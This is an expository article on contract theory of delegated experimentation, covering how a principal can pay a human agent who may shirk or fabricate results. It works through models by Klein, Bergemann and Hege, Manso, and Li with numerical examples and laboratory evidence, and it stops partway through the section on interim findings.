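# Delegated experimentation when the agent can fabricate results

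## The delegation problem and the cost of honest effort

Delegated experimentation is a subject in contract theory. A principal wants to know whether a hypothesis is true or a project is good, and must rely on an agent to find out. The principal might be a drug company that hires a scientist, an investor who funds a start-up, or a public agency that gives a grant to a laboratory. The principal pays for the search and sees the agent's report, but rarely sees the evidence behind it.

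Delegated experimentation combines two older problems, moral hazard and the bandit problem. Moral hazard arises when someone pays for effort they cannot observe. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), someone has to keep spending on an uncertain option to learn whether it is worth the money. The combination is harder than either problem alone because an agent who controls the effort also controls what everyone learns. If a year passes without a result, the principal cannot tell whether the hypothesis is false or the agent was idle, and any result that does appear may be fabricated.

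### What the agent can do and what the principal sees

Klein (2016), in *The importance of being honest*, combined both worries in one model. At every moment the agent can investigate honestly, shirk or fabricate. Honest investigation can produce a breakthrough, a success that proves the hypothesis, only if the hypothesis is true. Shirking produces nothing that the principal can see and gives the agent a private benefit, such as leisure or research money spent on himself. Fabrication uses a known technique to produce successes that look real but carry no information about the hypothesis. The agent knows how he obtained each success, but the principal observes only that it occurred and when. She values only the first real success.

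The principal sets a schedule of payments that depend on what she observes. Klein assumes limited liability, meaning that payments to the agent can never be negative. This excludes fines and entry fees, which an agent without savings could not pay anyway. The principal's harshest penalty for an agent who has produced nothing is therefore to pay him nothing, and much of the analysis below follows from this restriction.

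Models of delegated investigation also differ in what else the principal can use. Klein's principal can commit at the outset to a payment schedule and a deadline, and the agent knows she will keep to both. Without commitment, she would do whatever was best for her from each date onward, and the agent would plan for that. Some principals cannot use money. A committee that approves a colleague's study, for example, can only choose whom to trust and when to stop the work. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys work in which information and control replace pay. Models also differ in whether the principal ever learns the truth. An investor may eventually see whether the product sells, and can then tie the agent's pay to sales. Klein's principal never gets an independent check on a success, so her confidence in it has to rest on the agent's incentives.

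### Learning from silence

The usual model of the investigation is the exponential bandit of Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). If the hypothesis is true, an agent who works on it gets breakthroughs at random, following a Poisson process with an average rate of λ1 a year. The chance of one in any short interval dt is λ1·dt, however long he has already waited. If the hypothesis is false, work never produces a real breakthrough.

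One real breakthrough therefore settles the question, and the belief, meaning the probability that a party gives to the hypothesis, jumps to 1. Until then the belief falls. A false hypothesis is silent for certain, while a true one stays silent through t years of work with probability e^(−λ1·t). Starting from a belief p0, Bayes' rule gives, after t years of work without a breakthrough,

p_t = p0·e^(−λ1·t) / (p0·e^(−λ1·t) + 1 − p0).

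The odds, p_t/(1 − p_t), are simpler to follow than the belief itself. They start at p0/(1 − p0) and shrink by the factor e^(−λ1·t). The belief falls at the rate λ1·p_t·(1 − p_t), so without news it falls fastest near one half and hardly changes when the parties are already nearly sure. Hörner and Skrzypacz also describe the reverse case, where only a bad project produces news and the absence of news is encouraging. Research that aims at a discovery fits the first case better.

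The formula assumes that the agent has been working. If he has shirked, he knows that the lack of results is uninformative, so his belief doesn't change. The principal thinks he worked, so she lowers hers. An agent who shirks is therefore more optimistic than the principal thinks he is. He can plan to use that optimism later, and she has to allow for this when she sets his pay.

### An example and the efficient stopping time

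In a numerical example, the initial belief that the hypothesis is true is p0 = 0.6. Honest work produces real breakthroughs at a rate of λ1 = 1 a year if the hypothesis is true, and faking produces fake ones at λ0 = 0.5 a year whether it is true or not. A real breakthrough is worth 10 to the principal, and shirking is worth s = 2 a year to the agent. The belief falls to 0.36 after one year of honest work without a breakthrough and to 0.17 after two. An agent who idled for the first six months still holds a belief of 0.6 when the principal's has dropped to 0.48. Because the agent does not know whether the hypothesis is true, he expects honest work to produce breakthroughs at the rate p_t·λ1, where p_t is his current belief. After about five months of honest work without a breakthrough, his belief falls below one half, and he expects faking to produce an apparent breakthrough sooner than honest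 work would.

Suppose first that the principal does the work herself and gives up 2 a year while she does it. In another instant of work, she gains 10 with probability p_t·λ1·dt and gives up 2·dt, so she should continue until p_t·λ1·10 falls to 2, at a belief of 0.2. Without a breakthrough, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of 6, in ln 6 ≈ 1.79 years. Klein's principal stops exactly at break-even, however patient she is, because there is nothing left to gain after the first breakthrough. In classical bandit problems, a patient player continues somewhat below the break-even belief because what he learns may pay off later. If the hypothesis is true, the principal has a five in six chance of proving it before she stops. Without discounting, the project is worth about 2.57 to her, after subtracting the 2 a year.

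### The least reward for honest work

Now suppose the principal delegates to an agent who cannot fake results. The expected cost of motivating this agent can also apply when faking is possible. Klein shows that if real work on a true hypothesis brings successes faster than faking does, a principal who pays for later successes can keep the agent honest at no greater expected cost than if faking were impossible.

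The principal pays the agent w_t for a first success at time t and nothing if he reports no success. The project ends at that success or at a deadline T, whichever comes first. An agent who has worked up to t compares working with shirking over the next instant dt, planning to work from then on in either case. Shirking gives him s·dt. Working gives him w_t with probability p_t·λ1·dt, but a success also ends the project and his chance of earning a later reward.

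What is that lost chance worth? More than he would have guessed a moment earlier. A success can happen only if the hypothesis is true, so the future that he forfeits is that of someone with a true hypothesis on his hands, for whom rewards would have kept arriving at the full rate λ1. With a discount rate r, that future is worth

J_t = ∫ from t to T of λ1·e^(−(r+λ1)(τ−t))·w_τ dτ,

and he is willing to work if

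p_t·λ1·w_t ≥ s + p_t·λ1·J_t.

This is what conditions (2) and (4) in Klein's paper amount to when one puts them together. Any slack in the inequality is money wasted, so the cheapest schedule makes it an equality at every date: w_t = s/(p_t·λ1) + J_t. The difficulty is that J_t contains all the later rewards. Differentiating J_t and putting the expression for w_t back in makes the terms in λ1 cancel, and leaves dJ_t/dt = r·J_t − s/p_t, with J_T = 0 at the deadline. The solution gives the least reward that keeps him working:

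w_t = s/(p_t·λ1) + ∫ from t to T of e^(−r(τ−t))·s/p_τ dτ.

The first term is the payment for effort at the current instant, and it would be enough if the agent had no future rewards to consider. The integral is the procrastination rent, the extra reward the principal needs to offer today because an agent who succeeds today gives up the chance of a reward tomorrow.

With T = 1 and no discounting, the reward at the start is 7.62, of which 3.33 pays for effort and 4.29 is procrastination rent. Halfway through the year the two parts are 4.20 and 2.43. At the deadline the rent is zero and the reward is 5.62. The payment for effort is higher by then because success is unlikely at a belief of 0.36. The total reward falls by 2 a year, which equals the value of shirking. An agent who has just succeeded therefore gains nothing by hiding the success and shirking before he reports it, and with any discounting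 he would lose.

In general, whether the reward falls over time depends on how patient the parties are, because growing pessimism raises it and the approaching deadline lowers it. The reward falls when the parties are patient, as in the example, but rises when they are very impatient, since the rent then hardly matters.

The integral has two parts, and the literature does not agree on names for them. In the example, 2.00 of the initial 4.29 compensates the agent for the year of possible shirking that an early success takes away. The other 2.29 arises because beliefs fall. Klein uses the term "procrastination rent" only for this second part. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, a 1997 working paper by Bergemann and Hege published as an article the following year, has much the same three-part formula for an entrepreneur who can divert an investor's money. There the part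 due to falling beliefs is called a "learning rent", because the entrepreneur would lose it if the investor could track her true belief. Putting off work is attractive because the agent then stays more optimistic than the other party realizes, and the two names describe different sides of this temptation.

### Why the principal stops early

The deadline is the principal's choice too, and the rent depends on it. For the example without discounting, the figures are these:

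| Deadline (years) | Reward for success at the start | Reward for success at the deadline | Chance that a true hypothesis gets proved | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.20 | 4.20 | 39% | 1.24 |
| 0.74 | 6.26 | 4.79 | 52% | 1.37 |
| 1.00 | 7.62 | 5.62 | 63% | 1.22 |
| 1.79 | 13.58 | 10.00 | 83% | −1.15 |

With the efficient deadline of 1.79 years, she would pay the full value of a breakthrough that came at the deadline, and more than the full value of one that came earlier. Her best deadline is about 0.74 years, when the belief is still 0.42, more than twice the break-even level.

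The reason is that an extension costs her money on successes that would have come anyway. Suppose that she moves a deadline of one year back by a week. In that week she gains the chance of a late success, on which she would make a profit of 10 − 5.62. But every agent who might succeed earlier now has a week more to look forward to, and she has to raise the reward at every earlier date by about 0.11 to keep him working. Klein calls the two the marginal and the intramarginal effect. In the example they balance when

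e^(−T)·(10 − 2/p_T) = (2/p_T)·(1 − e^(−T)),

which simplifies to p_T = 0.2·e^T. Together with the belief formula this gives e^(−T) ≈ 0.479, hence T ≈ 0.74. In general she stops when the belief has fallen to e^(λ1·T) times its break-even level, so she always stops too soon if the project was worth starting.

The principal's loss is part waste and part transfer to the agent. With the deadline at 0.74, the project yields 1.91 net of the agent's forgone benefit, compared with 2.57 under the efficient rule, so 0.66 is wasted. The principal keeps 1.37 of the 1.91, and the agent gets the other 0.54 as rent.

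Higher stakes do not solve the problem. If the breakthrough were worth 20 instead of 10, the efficient stopping time would rise to 2.60 years, but the principal's deadline would rise only to 1.16 years. She would stop at a belief of 0.32, even though the break-even belief would be 0.1. Greater initial optimism also widens the gap, since an agent who believes in the project is more inclined to count on succeeding later. Impatience on both sides does not help either. The discount rate drops out of the condition for the best deadline because impatience reduces the cost and benefit of an extension in the same proportion.

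In theory, the principal can do better by hiring a succession of agents, each for a very short spell. No agent then has a future reward to wait for, so the rent disappears and she continues experimenting until the belief falls to the efficient cutoff of 0.2. Klein's result requires each new agent to observe how hard his predecessors worked, so that he starts from the right belief. This is a demanding requirement, because the delegation problem arises from effort being hard to observe.

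### Who holds the bargaining power, and who can commit

In Bergemann and Hege's model, funding stops too early even though the investor only breaks even, so a principal's wish for a larger share of a smaller surplus may not fully explain early stopping. The entrepreneur has no wealth, but she makes the contract offers to competing investors and so collects the entire surplus. If a project costs c per unit of success probability and pays R on success, it is efficient to continue until the belief that the project is good falls to c/R. When investors finance one period at a time, funding ends at 2c/R. Each period's expected return must cover the money spent and also leave the entrepreneur at least what she could gain by diverting that money, which is the same amount.

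A long-term contract eases this problem. The investor takes a larger share of early successes and in return keeps funding the project through a later period in which he expects to lose money. Funding then lasts longer than under period-by-period finance, though never longer than is efficient. It may still end too soon, because a longer horizon raises the minimum pay that keeps the entrepreneur honest, and that minimum can exceed the project's net value. A long contract may also add little. In the example, with the 2 a year now the investor's money and no discounting, period-by-period finance ends after 0.81 years and the best long-term contract after about 0.84, while the efficient time to stop is 1.79. So funding can end far too early even when the contract gives the agent all the surplus. In Bergemann and Hege's model, a valuable enough project may still be funded until the efficient date,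 whereas in Klein's the principal always stops before it.

Both models allow binding promises. Without them, the principal might not keep to the deadline. When the principal in the example reaches 0.74 years without a success, her belief is 0.42 and the project still looks profitable. If she could reconsider, she would want to extend the deadline by 0.45 years. An agent who foresaw this would act from the start as if the deadline were later, and the reward meant to keep him working would be too small.

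Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, study this situation when the principal makes the offers and cannot commit to future ones. They identify a dynamic agency cost. The better the agent's prospects after a failure, the more expensive it is to motivate him now, so the principal would like those prospects to be poor. In the efficient equilibria, the agent works as much as possible during an initial phase, and then both parties switch to the worst continuation equilibrium. The switch acts roughly like a deadline. It is credible without a promise because neither party gains by deviating when each expects the other to follow it. The working-paper version, Hörner and Samuelson (2009), in *Incentives for Experimenting Agents*, adds that equilibria in which behaviour depends on history beyond the current state can make the principal, and sometimes both parties, better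 off.

Observing the agent does not replace commitment. *The Financing of Innovation* (Bergemann and Hege, 2005) compares an investor who can observe how the entrepreneur uses the funds with one who cannot, and finds that funding stops too early in both cases. With observation, the reason is a lack of commitment. Without it, the reason is the rents that the entrepreneur earns on her private information. Over time, the release of funds becomes tighter if the investor can observe their use and looser if the investor cannot.

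Klein's principal has full commitment power and still stops early, so the procrastination rent alone is enough to shorten the search. Lack of commitment is a further handicap. The mechanism in these models depends on an agent who gains from delay. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) contrasts them with its own model, in which front-loading appears even though both sides want success as soon as possible, and the agent's hidden choice is which approaches to explore.

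### Limited liability and hidden ability

The agent keeps his rent because the principal cannot charge him for it in advance. If he had money, she could sell him the project. He would pay her 2.57 at the start, receive the full 10 for a breakthrough, and bear the full loss from any idling, so he would work for the efficient 1.79 years and she would keep the entire surplus. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, reaches the same conclusion in a model where the agent also makes discoveries along the way that only he can see. In that model, the principal would get the efficient schedule and keep all the gains if effort were observable or payments could be negative.

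Selling the project works only if the principal knows what to charge. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies an agent who privately knows his ability, the probability that a period of his work succeeds when the project is good. The main model leaves out limited liability and gives the principal full commitment, so neither of the problems described so far arises. If she knows his ability, she sells him the project. If she does not know it but can observe his effort, she pays him his cost for each period worked, and he has no reason to lie about his ability. In both cases the search is efficient and she keeps the surplus. She falls short of that outcome only when his effort and ability are both hidden.

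She then offers two contracts and lets the agent pick. The able agent works for the efficient length of time. The less able agent typically stops too early, although he may also reach the efficient date when time is discrete. The difference comes from which agent can profitably imitate the other. She can make the able agent's contract risky, with a payment up front and a heavy penalty for failure, which deters the less able agent at no cost to her because he is more likely to fail. But an able agent can always match the less able agent's chances of success by working less, so he can do at least as well as him under the less able agent's contract, and she has to pay him a rent to give that up. She shortens the less able agent's contract to make this imitation less rewarding.

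Halac and colleagues show that a more able agent should not always get more time, even when nothing is hidden. A month of his work is worth more, but a month without success is also stronger evidence against the project, so his belief in it falls faster. In the example, an agent with a success rate of 0.5 a year should stop after 1.62 years, one with a rate of 1 after 1.79, and one with a rate of 2 after 1.30.

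In Halac and colleagues' contracts, the less able agent's bonus for success rises until the end date, whereas the reward in the example falls. This is because a success in Klein's model ends the private benefit that the agent could have drawn from the project, so an early success needs extra compensation. Halac and colleagues treat effort as a plain cost, which the agent no longer bears after a success. If the example is changed to treat effort this way, with a one-year deadline, the reward stays at 5.62 without discounting and rises over time with discounting. Such a contract amounts to a sale with a promise to buy back the output at prices set in advance. Halac and colleagues give the example of contract farming, in which a company sells seed to a farmer and agrees beforehand on what it will pay for the crop.

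In the model, when effort and ability are hidden, a larger share of able agents, or higher ability all round, can lower the average chance of success, because the principal responds by cutting the less able agents' time still further. If nothing were hidden, the same changes would raise it. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the researchers are poor, which is awkward for anyone who wants to judge a research programme by its results.

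## Paying only for repeated success

The rewards calculated so far keep an agent from idling, but the calculation assumes that every success he reports is real. If he can fake a success, rewarding the first success no longer works, and the principal has to pay for later ones.

Klein models honest work, faking and shirking as three arms of a slot machine, among which the agent can divide his time. He gives up the same thing for an hour of faking as for an hour of honest work, namely an hour of shirking.

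The principal cannot tell which arm produced a success. She wants to ensure, at the lowest expected cost, that the agent works honestly until the first success. What he does afterwards makes no difference to her, so she can design the rest of the project purely as an incentive for that honest work.

### Why a reward for the first success fails

Suppose the principal pays for the first success and then ends the project. Honest work produces that success at rate p_t·λ1, and faking produces it at rate λ0. In the running example, faking becomes faster once the belief falls below λ0/λ1 = 0.5, which happens after ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 years.

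A larger reward does not help, because it raises the returns to faking and honest work in the same proportion. At the principal's best deadline of 0.74 years, the belief is 0.42 and the reward is 4.79. Honest work then earns the agent 2.00 a year and faking earns him 2.39. If she multiplied the reward by ten, he would earn 20.0 a year from honest work and 23.9 from faking.

With this deadline, the agent would prefer to fake even at the start, when honest work is still the faster route. The reason is that an honest success costs him a future worth J_t, whereas an agent who fakes learns nothing and values the lost future at only p_t·J_t. He therefore prefers honest work only if

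p_t·λ1·(w_t − J_t) ≥ λ0·(w_t − p_t·J_t).

Rearranged, this is Klein's condition for a scheme that pays only for the first success:

(p_t·λ1 − λ0)·w_t ≥ p_t·(λ1 − λ0)·J_t.

The right-hand side is positive before the deadline, so no reward can satisfy the condition once p_t·λ1 has fallen to λ0. At the start of the example, w_t is 6.26 and J_t is 2.93. At these values, honest work is worth 2.00 a year to the agent and faking is worth 2.25.

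A principal who insists on paying for the first success therefore has to stop after 0.41 years. With a deadline that short, the schedule that prevents shirking also prevents faking. Her expected profit is then 1.11, compared with 1.37 if the agent could not fake results.

### When no payment can buy honesty

Klein shows that if faking is at least as fast as honest work on a true hypothesis (λ0 ≥ λ1), no payment schedule, however generous, makes honest work the agent's best choice.

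The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some schedule makes honest work best, and let p_t be the belief of an agent who has worked honestly until t without a success. The principal would see the first success arrive at rate p_t·λ1. Once it arrived, the agent would know the hypothesis was true, and further honest work would produce successes at rate λ1.

Suppose instead that the agent never investigates. Before the first success, he spends a fraction p_t·λ1/λ0 of his time faking and idles for the rest. His fakes arrive at the rate λ0·(p_t·λ1/λ0) = p_t·λ1, the same rate as honest successes. After the first success, he replaces each hour of honest work in the original plan with λ1/λ0 hours of faking, which is at most one hour. Successes, and therefore payments, follow the same probability distribution as under the original plan, but he also idles for at least a fraction 1 − p_t·λ1/λ0 of the period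 before the first success. He is strictly better off, so honest work was not his best choice.

If faking in the example produced successes at a rate of 1 a year, the agent could match the honest pattern at the start by faking 60% of the time. He would be idle the other 40%, which would be worth 0.8 a year to him, and his idle share would grow as the belief behind the honest pattern fell.

When λ0 is below λ1, this imitation fails after the first success, because an honest agent can then produce successes at rate λ1, while an agent who only fakes cannot exceed λ0. Before the first success, the imitation can still be perfect, since an honest agent who has become pessimistic expects few successes. The principal can therefore reliably tell the two apart only by later successes. Klein conjectures that this extends to the case where λ1 is uncertain, so that honesty should be achievable as long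 as the agent gives some probability to a rate above λ0.

### The test after the first success

In Klein's solution, the principal pays nothing for the first success, which instead opens a short test with a large prize. She starts from the value w_t she wants an honest agent to expect when he has his first success at time t. She then chooses the number m of further successes he must produce, the length Δ of the window for producing them, and the prize V.

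The number m has to be large enough that even an agent who faked his first success would rather try for the prize honestly. If his belief is p, the probability that honest work produces exactly m successes in the window is p·(λ1Δ)^m·e^(−λ1Δ)/m!. If he fakes throughout, the probability is (λ0Δ)^m·e^(−λ0Δ)/m!. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio

p·(λ1/λ0)^m·e^(−(λ1−λ0)Δ).

Each further success multiplies the ratio by λ1/λ0, which is greater than 1, so the ratio eventually exceeds 1 for any positive p. In the example, with a belief of 0.42 and a window of 0.1 years, the ratio is 0.80 for m = 1, 1.59 for m = 2 and 3.18 for m = 3. Klein assumes the whole project has a finite horizon, so the belief can never fall to zero and a single m works for every agent, however pessimistic.

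The window must be short because an agent who faked his way into the test can still give up and idle. Without discounting, idling is worth at most s·Δ to him, or 0.2 for a window of 0.1 years. Once m and Δ are fixed, the principal sets V so that an honest agent's expected gain is exactly w_t.

An agent who faked his first success learned nothing from it, so the test is worth less to him than to an honest agent. An honest agent knows that the hypothesis is true and values the test at w_t. The faker gives the hypothesis only probability p, and if it is false, honest work will never win him the prize. The test is therefore worth about p·w_t to him, plus at most s·Δ for the option to idle. No scheme could push its value to him below p·w_t, because he can always copy what an honest agent would do. Klein compares the test to a side bet that the agent must accept after his first success and that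 looks attractive only to someone who has seen real evidence.

### Why the option to fake costs the principal nothing

Under this scheme, honest work before the first success is worth p_t·λ1·(w_t − J_t) a year to the agent. The principal sets w_t as low as she can without making him shirk, so this equals s. Faking brings successes at the rate λ0, and each gives him a test worth p_t·w_t in place of a future worth p_t·J_t. Its value, leaving aside the small option to idle in the window, is

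λ0·p_t·(w_t − J_t) = (λ0/λ1)·s.

In the example, honest work and shirking are each worth 2 a year to the agent, and faking is worth 1. He would rather shirk than fake, so the principal only has to pay him enough to keep him from shirking. She would have to do that even if he couldn't fake results, so the possibility of faking doesn't change the values she promises, her best deadline or her expected profit.

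Paying the agent through later successes also adds no cost in the model, even though the principal has no use for those successes. A prize of V that the agent wins with probability q costs her q·V on average, the same as paying q·V immediately. Klein points out that she would therefore pay nothing to have a second agent check the first one's successes.

### How large the prize has to be

The expected payment is modest, but the prize can be enormous. The table shows how the prize grows in the example when the window is 0.1 years and the promised value is 5. The honest agent's chances are for a true hypothesis, since his first success has proved it.

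| Further successes required | Chance that an honest agent wins | Chance that an agent who keeps faking wins | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 53 |
| 2 | 0.47% | 0.12% | 1,069 |
| 3 | 0.015% | 0.0020% | about 32,300 |

With m = 2, the principal promises to pay more than 1,000 for a discovery worth 10 to her, and only one in 214 honest discoverers is paid.

Klein's proof asks for even more. It uses two conditions that guarantee a large enough m. If H is the longest that the project can last, including the test, and p_H is the belief after H years of fruitless honest work, they are

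(m − λ1·H)² > m > λ1·H and p_H·(λ1/λ0)^m > e^((λ1−λ0)·H).

For H = 1, m = 2 fails both conditions, since 1 < 2 and 1.42 < 1.65. Setting m = 3 satisfies both, since 4 > 3 and 2.84 > 1.65. The proof therefore leads to the last row of the table.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in the example the principal can manage with much less. Faking is worth only half as much as shirking there, which leaves her room to make the test easier. Honest work remains the agent's best choice as long as a faked first success leads to prospects worth no more than

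p_t·w_t + s·(1/λ0 − 1/λ1),

and the second term is 2. Suppose she asks for just one further success and allows half a year for it. An honest agent then wins with a probability of 39%, and a prize of about 12 gives him the promised 5. An agent with a belief of 0.42 who fakes his first success, and then keeps faking, expects about 2.8. The limit is 4.1, so he has no reason to start. Over the whole schedule, prizes between about 12 and 15 would be enough.

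The prize becomes extreme when faking is almost as fast as honest work. If λ0 were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the extra term would shrink from 2 to 0.22, and the bound on the value of idling would limit the window to about 0.11 years. At a belief of 0.42 and with a window of 0.1 years, the likelihood ratio would not exceed 1 until m = 9, and the prize for a promised value of 5 would be roughly two quadrillion. In theory, honesty still costs nothing extra at λ0 = 0.9 and becomes impossible only at λ0 = 1, but in practice it would become impossible well before λ0 reached 1.

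Klein finds that many schemes are equally cheap for the principal, including some that pay part of the reward at the first success and make only the rest depend on the test. The immediate part has to stay below s·(1/λ0 − 1/λ1)/(1 − p_t), and the test has to be strict and short. In the example, she could immediately pay almost 5 of the 6.26 for a success at the start and about 3.4 of the 4.79 for one at the deadline, so an honest discoverer would be sure of most of his reward.

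### What the scheme depends on

Risk neutrality is the most important assumption because the scheme replaces a sure payment with a chance at a prize. An agent with no other income whose satisfaction rises with the square root of his pay would value the chance of winning 1,069 at about 0.02 instead of 5. He would value even the half-year test, with its prize of 12, at only about 2. Klein expects that with a risk-averse agent, honesty would cost more, the principal would stop even earlier, and the option to fake would probably no longer be harmless. Any upper limit on what the principal can pay would also restrict her choice of m and Δ.

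The scheme also requires the principal to commit fully. After the first success, she knows all she wanted to know, but she must keep the project open and pay a prize for later successes that are worthless to her. She would back out if she could, and an agent who foresaw this would expect to gain nothing from a first success. Li identifies a similar problem with interim findings. A principal who cannot commit cuts the later bonuses to the minimum once she learns of a finding, so the agent conceals it. Fabrication without commitment needs a different analysis, which comes later.

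Success also has to be repeatable. A laboratory that has found a real chemical effect can produce it again, but proving the same theorem a second time adds no new evidence. The two rates have to stay constant too. If the agent got better at faking with practice, his later successes would no longer distinguish him from an honest agent.

To choose m, the principal only needs to know that λ1 exceeds λ0 by some margin and that the agent's belief cannot fall below some positive level. To set the prize, she needs the exact value of λ1. If the true rate in the example were 0.9 instead of 1, two successes in 0.1 years would be 18% less likely and the promised 5 would be worth only 4.1. Since the schedule leaves the agent indifferent between working and shirking, an agent who knew the true rate would shirk. A principal unsure of λ1 would also keep learning about it during the test, and Klein notes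 that the agent could manipulate what she learns.

The scheme also requires that faking not take much less effort than honest work. Suppose an agent who fakes keeps a share k of the benefit of idling. Faking is then worth k·s + (λ0/λ1)·s, which makes it less attractive than shirking only if k is below 1 − λ0/λ1. In the example, the scheme starts to fail when k exceeds one half. This is a serious restriction for research, where inventing data is usually far less work than collecting it.

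Klein also mentions that faking might be more attractive to an agent who could hide fake successes and report them when he liked. He could save up a few before reporting the first, then pass the test within days. The model rules this out by assuming that the principal sees every success as it occurs.

Klein presents the scheme as a study of what is possible in theory and expects real incentives to be less steep. His closest real example is professional sport, where the most lucrative contracts go to the few athletes with a long record of wins.

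### Rewarding later success and tolerating early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) also recommends paying for later success, but for an agent who is tempted to play safe. In each of two periods, the agent can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but an early success makes it look better than the conventional one. The principal wants him to try the new method, keep it if it succeeds and return to the conventional one if it fails. She sees successes and failures but not which method he used.

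The cheapest contract that gets the agent to try a new method pays nothing for a success in the first period. The conventional method is more likely to produce an early success, so paying for one would encourage the agent to use it. Waiting also gives the principal more information, because an agent who has found a good new method is more likely to succeed again. She therefore pays for two successes in a row. She also pays for a success that follows a failure, since the agent has to keep working after failing. An agent who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

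The principal may even pay for an early failure. Suppose that the conventional method succeeds 70% of the time, and that there is a 55% chance that the new method always works and a 45% chance that it never does. Two successes in a row have a probability of 55% with the new method and 49% with the conventional one, so they are weak evidence of which method the agent used. A first-period failure has a probability of 45% with the new method and 30% with the conventional one, so it is better evidence that he experimented. If the new method is also costly enough for him, the principal pays for the failure. She then has to raise the reward for two successes too, because otherwise the agent would idle to collect the payment for failure.

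Klein's principal never pays an agent who has produced nothing. Klein attributes the payment for failure in Manso's model to its two-period set-up, which gives the principal very few signals. In continuous time, she can make the test as precise as she likes by requiring more successes. The models also differ in their easy option, since a success with Manso's conventional method is real and valuable to the principal, whereas a fake is worth nothing to her.

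Commitment is essential in both. Manso shows that if the principal can only offer contracts for one period at a time, she must pay more to get the agent to explore. If the new method is burdensome enough for the agent, she cannot get the agent to explore at all. An agent who only has to repeat the conventional method needs no long-term promise.

### A laboratory test of exploration

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these predictions with 379 subjects. Their experiment studied exploration but not fabrication, because a computer calculated the profits and the subjects could not fake them.

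Each subject ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, the price, and the colour, sugar and lemon content of the drink. A letter from the previous manager described a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried another location. The most profitable location was the school, but subjects who moved there had to change at least two other choices to match the old profits. Three groups differed only in how Ederer and Manso paid them:

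| Pay | Subjects | Choices outside the business district, periods 1–10 | Subjects at the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | about 60% | 102 |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | about 40% | 96 |
| Half of the profits from periods 11–20 | 47 | 82% | about 80% | 111 |

Paying only for later profits worked best on every measure in the table, and its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant. Subjects paid this way spent about 31 seconds on each decision, as long as those who shared in all profits, while those on a fixed wage spent 24. A standard model of effort would predict that subjects paid only for later profits idle for the first ten periods, when they earn nothing.

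Subjects might also have taken the pay scheme as a hint that exploring was worthwhile. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 subjects both profit-sharing schemes and used a die roll to choose which one applied. In the last period, 69% of those paid for later profits were at the school, compared with 39% of those paid for all profits.

Two other groups had the same delayed pay but faced dismissal after ten periods if their profits had been too low. Among subjects who were not dismissed, only 45% ended at the school in the group without severance pay, and 65% in the group with it. Dismissed subjects made up 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and compared locations after ten periods, the threat of dismissal still reduced success, but the benefit of severance pay was no longer statistically significant.

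Among subjects who shared in all profits, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to find the school. Ederer and Manso could not assign risk aversion at random, so they warn that some other trait might explain the difference. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that real agents would respond to Klein's rare, enormous prizes as risk-neutral agents would.

In a second experiment, 30 subjects chose between staying at home, prospecting on a mountain that yielded gold half of the time, and prospecting on one that yielded it either always or never. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of always yielding gold, 24 subjects tried it first if only second-period gold counted towards their pay, compared with 9 if all gold counted. When the chance was only 5%, paying only for second-period gold led 17 subjects to stay at home in the first period and reduced the principal's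 expected profit to 59 nuggets, from the 76 she would have made by paying for all gold.

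## Interim findings that only the agent can see

Some successes are hard to fake. For example, a company that pays for drug research can see whether the drug passes a well-run trial. But long before the trial, the scientist may notice signs of promise that only he can interpret. Li studies this situation, in which the agent may lie about interim findings but the principal can verify the final success, so she doesn't need Klein's tests of later success.

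If the agent disclosed an interim finding, the principal would learn that the project deserves more time. She could also pay him less, because an agent who knows that the project is good will work for a smaller bonus. He therefore has a reason to keep the finding to himself.

### The model and its three constraints

The project is either good or bad. In each period, the agent either works, at a cost of c to himself, or shirks, which costs nothing and produces nothing. A period of work brings success with probability p_H if the project is good and with a smaller probability p_L if it is bad. A success earns the principal π and ends the relationship. Unlike in Klein's model, a success does not prove that the project was good, because a bad project can also succeed.

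Each period of work on a good project also produces a finding with probability q_H. Bad projects never produce findings, so a finding proves that the project is good, but it has no other value. Li assumes that work is worth its cost on a good project but not on a bad one. The principal can commit to a contract, and payments to the agent cannot be negative.

In Li's worked example, c = 1, p_H = 0.5, p_L = 0.1, q_H = 0.1 and π = 8. The initial belief that the project is good is 0.75, and nobody discounts the future. Each period of work that brings neither a success nor a finding multiplies the odds of a good project by

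(1 − p_H)(1 − q_H)/(1 − p_L) = 0.5.

The agent's belief therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.60, 0.43 and 0.27 after one, two and three such periods. His estimated chance of success in the next period of work falls from 0.40 to 0.34, 0.27 and 0.21. The efficient plan is to give up after six periods of work without a finding, but to continue until success after a finding. This plan is worth 4.23 in total.

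The principal may offer wages, severance pay, bonuses for success and payments for reports, all of which may depend on whether and when the agent reports a finding. Three constraints matter for her choice. The effort constraint is that an agent without a finding must not gain by idling for a period. The no-concealing constraint is that an agent with a finding must not gain by reporting it late. The no-faking constraint is that an agent without a finding must not gain by claiming one.

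### Pay when both parties see the finding

Suppose first that findings are public. After a finding, the principal offers a bonus of c/p_H, which is 2 in the example. The agent expects to receive 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals his cost, so he earns no rent but is willing to work until he succeeds.

Before a finding, the agent needs a larger bonus. Bonuses of 2.50, 2.94 and 3.68 in the first three periods would just cover his expected cost if he had worked all along. But they would not keep him working, because if he idles today, his belief stays the same and he can do today's work tomorrow for a higher bonus. He gives up only the last period of work, in which the bonus just covers his cost. Without discounting, today's bonus must therefore be as high as tomorrow's, so the principal has to offer 3.68 in all three periods. This gives the agent an expected payoff of 0.616.

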